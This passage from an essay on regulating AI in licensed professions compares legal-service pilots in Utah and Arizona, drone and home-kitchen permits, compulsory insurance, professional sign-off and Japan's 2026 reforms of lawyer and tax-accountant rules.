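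The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let AI prescribe drugs with only FDA authorisation and the state's permission (Workman 2026, *Automating Licensed Professions*). The bill does not settle who pays if the AI prescribes the wrong drug, which is the most important question in designing a licence.

### Trials that widen on data

Utah's prescribing pilots relax supervision as results come in. The state's Supreme Court had already tried something similar with legal services. In August 2020 it began to admit companies with non-lawyer owners, and some that gave advice through software or non-lawyers, provided they reported their results. Its regulators looked for three harms: a wrong legal outcome, a client's failure to use a right because of ignorance or bad advice, and the purchase of a service the client didn't need.

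Clients made fewer than one complaint of harm per thousand services. That is reassuring, but clients seldom complain about mistakes they can't see. Lawyers also still did much of the work, so the record provides little evidence about software acting alone.

Arizona abolished its ban on non-lawyer ownership of law firms from January 2021 without holding a trial first, and licensed firms with such owners instead. Each firm must appoint a lawyer responsible for compliance, and owners who are not qualified may not practise law. Researchers at Stanford Law School found that the number of these firms grew from 19 in 2022 to 136 by April 2025, while the number in Utah's trial fell from 39 to 11. Utah had tightened its entry rules to favour companies that would serve people who otherwise go without help.

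Arizona's growth shows that investors want to own law firms, but it is less clear that poorer clients have benefited. Many of the new firms pursue injury claims, often for clients in other states. In 2025 California restricted its lawyers from sharing contingency fees with these firms.

A trial also needs many cases to measure rare errors. If a service completes *n* cases without a serious mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 500 such cases, Rosa, whose website assesses eviction notices, could show only that her error rate was probably below 0.6%. Twenty operators using the same model could pool 10,000 such cases and lower that limit to 0.03%. Pooling works for errors that come from the model, but it could hide errors from one operator who had set the model up badly.

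### Small permits for drones and home kitchens

Before 2016 an American business that wanted to fly a small drone generally needed a special exemption and someone with a conventional pilot's licence. The Federal Aviation Administration then replaced this requirement with rules known as Part 107. To get a certificate, an applicant must be at least 16 and pass a security check and a 60-question multiple-choice test, which costs about $175. There is no flying test. More than 400,000 people have obtained the certificate. Hobbyists take only a short, free online test.

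The FAA's Part 107 drone rules rely more on limits than on the exam. The drone must weigh less than 55 pounds, stay below 400 feet in most places and remain within sight. Without an FAA waiver, a pilot may fly only one drone at a time, so a single certificate holder cannot run a fleet. Part 107 does not require insurance, so a pilot whose drone injures someone may be unable to pay compensation.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules for more automated drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The company would hold the permission, and the staff overseeing the flights would not need pilot certificates. That makes sense, because a pilot exam tests the wrong skills when software does the flying. An exam for Rosa would have the same weakness. It could check that she knows when to send a tenant to a lawyer, but most of the errors on her site would come from the model, which the exam wouldn't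 test.

Home-kitchen laws limit how much people can sell and how risky the food can be. American states let people sell foods such as bread and jam from home with little or no inspection. California counties may also permit home cooks who pass a food-safety exam and an inspection to sell up to 90 hot meals a week and about $100,000 worth a year, but they may not serve raw oysters. Known outbreaks seem to be rare, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it appears because health officials may not trace a few upset stomachs to one kitchen.

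A comparable permit for legal help might cover only eviction notices, cap the number of clients and require the operator to keep every conversation for inspection. Getting the permit would have to take little time and money. In 2012 Washington State created a licence for legal technicians, who could help people with family law cases without being lawyers. Applicants at first had to complete 3,000 hours of supervised work as well as classes and exams. About 40 people held the licence when the state's Supreme Court voted in 2020 to end the programme.

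### Insurance in place of a licence

Friedman's alternative was to let anyone practise, certify those who met a standard and rely on lawsuits to deal with the rest. English wills test part of this idea, because anyone in England may write a will for a client. In 2011 the Legal Services Consumer Panel, an official watchdog, had experts assess about 100 wills that volunteers had obtained as ordinary customers. Roughly a quarter failed, and solicitors did about as badly as unregulated will-writers. The sample was small, but the results suggest that a professional licence does not guarantee competent routine work. They also show that experts can find many problems that customers miss.

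Lawsuits are little use against an operator without assets, so this design needs compulsory insurance. Oregon has required lawyers in private practice to carry malpractice cover since the late 1970s, though most states do not. In principle, careful operators would also pay lower premiums. Suppose 25 of Rosa's 500 tenants get wrong advice and each loses $3,000. If they all claim, the insurer pays $75,000, or $150 for each tenant served. Rosa charges $50, so a premium that covered those claims would force her to improve her site or close it. If the site made only five such mistakes, the claims would come to $30 a tenant.

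But if only one in five harmed tenants notices the mistake, the insurer pays $30 per tenant on Rosa's site and $6 on the better one. Rosa can then stay in business, and 20 tenants bear their own losses. Insurance therefore works best where victims know they have been harmed, as they do after a car crash. In law and medicine, the insurer or the state would have to pay experts to audit finished cases.

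### A professional's signature

The least disruptive design keeps the present licence and requires its holder to approve whatever the AI produces. If the work is faulty, the client can sue the holder and the regulator can revoke the licence. Both protections depend on the holder having a real chance to catch mistakes.

Competition makes careful review difficult. A lawyer who charges $300 an hour adds $50 to the price of a document by reading it for ten minutes, but only $5 by glancing at it for one. Customers who can't see the difference will tend to choose the cheaper service. In 2010 it emerged that American mortgage companies had employees sign foreclosure affidavits in bulk without checking them. One of these "robo-signers" testified to signing about 10,000 documents a month. The signers were office staff, not licensed professionals, but they were swearing to facts in court cases in which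 people could lose their homes.

Liability can also make professionals too cautious. Before the current generation of models, MedTech Dive reported a warning from law professors that doctors might use AI only to confirm what they had already decided, because the law protects doctors who follow standard care. Patients would then miss out on better care whenever the AI was right and the doctor was wrong.

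A regulator could test whether signing is a formality by planting known errors in the documents awaiting signature. Airports test baggage screeners this way, projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags. A signer who catches none of the planted errors contributes only a name and insurance cover. If the AI makes a serious mistake in 1% of documents and the signer catches six planted errors out of ten, about 0.4% of documents would still go out with one.

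### What a credential is for when judgement is cheap

Lovén (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Oulu in Finland, makes a broader case against the present licence in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*. Lovén argues that AI now produces competent-looking judgement at almost no cost, while a professional credential certifies human judgement, which used to be scarce. The law still requires a physician to prescribe, but a model may have done much of the reasoning, and the credential cannot show how much. The small number of licence holders also keeps prices high even though the work costs little to produce. Lovén expects this gap to be politically unstable.

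The best reply is that when anybody can produce a "competent-looking" contract or diagnosis, its appearance no longer shows whether it is right, so someone who checks it and answers for it becomes more valuable. Lovén largely accepts this, since the essay lists verified information and legitimacy among the things becoming scarce. Licences have also always done more than certify skill, because a regulator can revoke them, as when a surgeon loses the right to practise.

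The reply justifies checking and responsibility, but not the required years of training or the limits on who may compete. If a signature costs the client $100 and the checking and insurance behind it cost $20, the other $80 comes from restricted entry. Lovén suggests credentials that match the remaining job more closely. One would certify a particular way of working with AI, much as pilots need a separate rating for some types of aircraft. Another would make the holder strictly liable for every AI output they sign, which would give them a reason to check. But strict liability favours large firms, which can spread the occasional big claim over many clients.

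### Japan redraws the line around legal and tax work

Japan's government plans to adjust the rules that reserve work for lawyers and tax accountants, so that bans on unqualified practice don't hold back AI services, according to *日, 변호사·세무사 업무 AI 도입 규제 완화 제도 정비 추진* (정, 2026), a Korean report citing the Yomiuri newspaper. On 22 October 2026, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara asked ministers to prepare rules for the best mix of AI and people and to settle the reform principles by the end of the year (Prime Minister's Office of Japan).

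Japan's Ministry of Justice had already issued a guideline in August on legal services for businesses. Article 72 of the Attorneys Act forbids non-lawyers to handle legal matters as a business for reward. Under the guideline, whether a service is allowed depends on whether it is designed for disputes, meaning cases where a legal conflict has broken out or is almost inevitable. Companies may generally sell AI that researches law, reviews contracts or supports internal investigations, if they have safeguards against misuse. A service built to write court papers or settlement agreements without a lawyer is likely to break the law.

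The guideline also addresses OpenAI's argument that the user, not the company, does the legal work. A provider that designs software to give legal advice in response to prompts may count as doing that work, even though the customer types the question. The provider of a general tool is at less risk, but it may become responsible if it knows that more than an exceptional few customers use the tool for disputes and takes no reasonable steps to prevent this. Because providers have no duty to monitor use actively, they could lower their legal risk by not checking.

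The ministry recommends that a qualified lawyer help design any service that gives case-specific legal assessments, and not merely lend their name to it. The lawyer would check the specifications, later changes and warnings to users. This is more practical than having a lawyer read every document, because a good design decision affects all of them. But it doesn't guarantee that anyone checks the answer a particular customer receives.

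In November a government panel began to consider licensed work more widely. 日本時事新聞's *AIが予算超えの注文をしたら誰の責任か* (2026) describes its draft approach, which depends on who uses the AI and what it is built for. A tax accountant who drafts a return with AI would usually have no problem, but a company that sold the public a service whose main purpose was to replace the accountant would run a high risk. Under a draft principle, the government should generally use AI once it is shown to be at least as accurate and safe as people, while letting users ask for a human. *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026), a Jiji Press report, adds that the panel will examine whether users, providers or developers should be responsible for an AI agent's mistakes.

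In its interim report in December, the council said that humans should make the final decisions and bear final responsibility (Jiji Press, *Japan Govt to Draw Up AI, Digital Reform Principles*, 2026). The government will examine more than 16,000 regulations to see whether AI can take over checks that people now make in person or by eye. A separate council plans to report around May 2027 on AI in the licensed professions and on robotaxis (日本時事新聞, *規制改革推進会議、5WGで審議開始*, 2026).

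Japan has therefore kept the human signature and relaxed the rules around it. Its distinction between disputed and undisputed matters suits a company that wants cheaper contract reviews, but does less for a tenant with an eviction notice, who is already in a dispute. Article 72 covers only legal work done for reward, so Rosa could help neighbours for free, but a paid website built for eviction cases would probably be unlawful. Japan is stricter about tax work, which it reserves for tax accountants even when the help is free.

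### Matching the design to the field

A combination of designs would suit privately owned robotaxis. The state could license the driving software once, because every car of the same model runs it, and give each owner a cheap permit that covers cleaning, maintenance and the number of cars. Compulsory insurance would pay victims before fault is settled, as in Britain. This would work because crashes are visible, cars record what happened, and insurers soon learn which cars are dangerous. An owner who neglects a car's sensors also endangers only the people that car encounters.

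The same combination would fail in medicine. Suppose Sam's neighbour passes a short exam, buys insurance and runs a diagnosis chatbot for 100 people. A missed cancer might not lead to a claim for years, and money would be poor compensation. The cap limits the number of victims, but errors would be caught early only if a doctor followed up with patients. For diagnosis, the better choice is a licensed system that starts with a narrow scope and keeps its autonomy only if follow-up results are good. Renewing stable prescriptions is a sensible place to start, since a pharmacist would still check each one before dispensing the drug.

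A supervised residency makes sense for each new clinic because patients and staff differ between clinics. Requiring one for every private Cybercab in Austin would waste effort, since it would test the same software on the same streets thousands of times.

Legal work is too varied for one licence design. For a will or a simple contract, certification and insurance may be enough if experts regularly audit a sample of the work. The English results suggest that solicitors need auditing too. An eviction hearing leaves no time to correct a mistake, but most tenants have no lawyer, so a limited permit that caps the number of clients and requires conversations to be saved could do more good than a ban. Custody and immigration cases have higher stakes, so a lawyer's signature is worth paying for if someone tests whether lawyers read what they sign.

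In trading, an exam would add little, because even professionals struggle to beat the market. The greater dangers are theft and conflicts of interest. A small permit for someone like Nora, who runs a trading agent for her friends, could require her to keep their money with a broker and disclose her own trades. The permit should cap the total invested as well as the number of clients. Insurance is a poor fit, because a policy covering ordinary losses would encourage her to gamble with other people's savings.
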